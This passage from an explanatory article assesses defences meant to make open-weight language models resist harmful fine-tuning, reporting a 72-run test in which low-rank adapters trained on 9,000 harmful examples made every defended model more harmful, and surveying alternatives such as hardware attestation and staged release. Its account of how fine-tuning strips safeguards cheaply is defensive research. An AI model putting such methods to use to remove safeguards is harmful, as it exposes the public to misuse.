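A delay helps less against deliberate attackers. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues accept that even a large training cost would deter only people with little skill or money, and would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons. Sharing makes the problem worse, because once one capable person has retrained the model and published it, everyone else can download it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

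### Is partial resistance worth having?

The case for partial resistance is that a safeguard can be useful without stopping everyone, because fewer people will attempt an attack that takes a lot of resources. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest that developers could combine defences to increase the resources needed. An attacker may also need to work out which defence a model has and how to get around it, which takes expertise as well as computing time.

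The argument against a guarantee is that a measured delay can be mistaken for lasting protection. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys fifteen defences and finds that each assumes the attacker is limited, for example to a small change to the weights or to the length of a short simulated attack. Nothing enforces those limits after release, so an attacker can train for longer.

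One test covered six of the defences on four models at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run trained low-rank adapters on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs. In every run, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended model on that scale.

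This result counts any increase in harmfulness, so it does not mean that all 72 attacks succeeded. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low on the Zephyr model throughout, and in several other runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability. The experiments also concern refusals more than removed knowledge. Even so, they make it hard to treat a result at one fixed number of steps as a safety margin.

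False confidence is dangerous mainly when it affects the decision to release a model. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule from research on adversarial attacks that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. At the rough prices estimated earlier, going from 50 steps to 500 costs an attacker less than $5. That small obstacle helps if the developer would have released the model anyway, but the defence increases the risk if the developer releases a dangerous model only because it withstood 500 steps in a test.

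### Alternatives to slowing training

For security against determined attackers, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues recommend looking beyond the loss surface. They name three possibilities:

- **Hardware attestation** lets a chip prove what software it is running, so a developer could restrict a model to approved systems.
- **Functional encryption** lets someone with the right key compute a chosen function of encrypted data without seeing the data itself.
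- **Model compilation** would distribute the model as a program that is hard to modify.

They have not tested any of these as protection for released models. All three would also make a model less open, since users could no longer freely inspect and change its weights.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues think shaping the loss surface's geometry may still help prevent accidents. A defence could control the directions in which a model's layers respond to particular data, so that only harmful training becomes difficult. They cite a July 2026 follow-up that develops curvature control for specific kinds of data, with guarantees that depend on stated assumptions about the attack.

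Casper and colleagues also recommend staged release. A developer first gives people limited access and watches for unexpected uses, while it can still add safeguards or withhold the weights.
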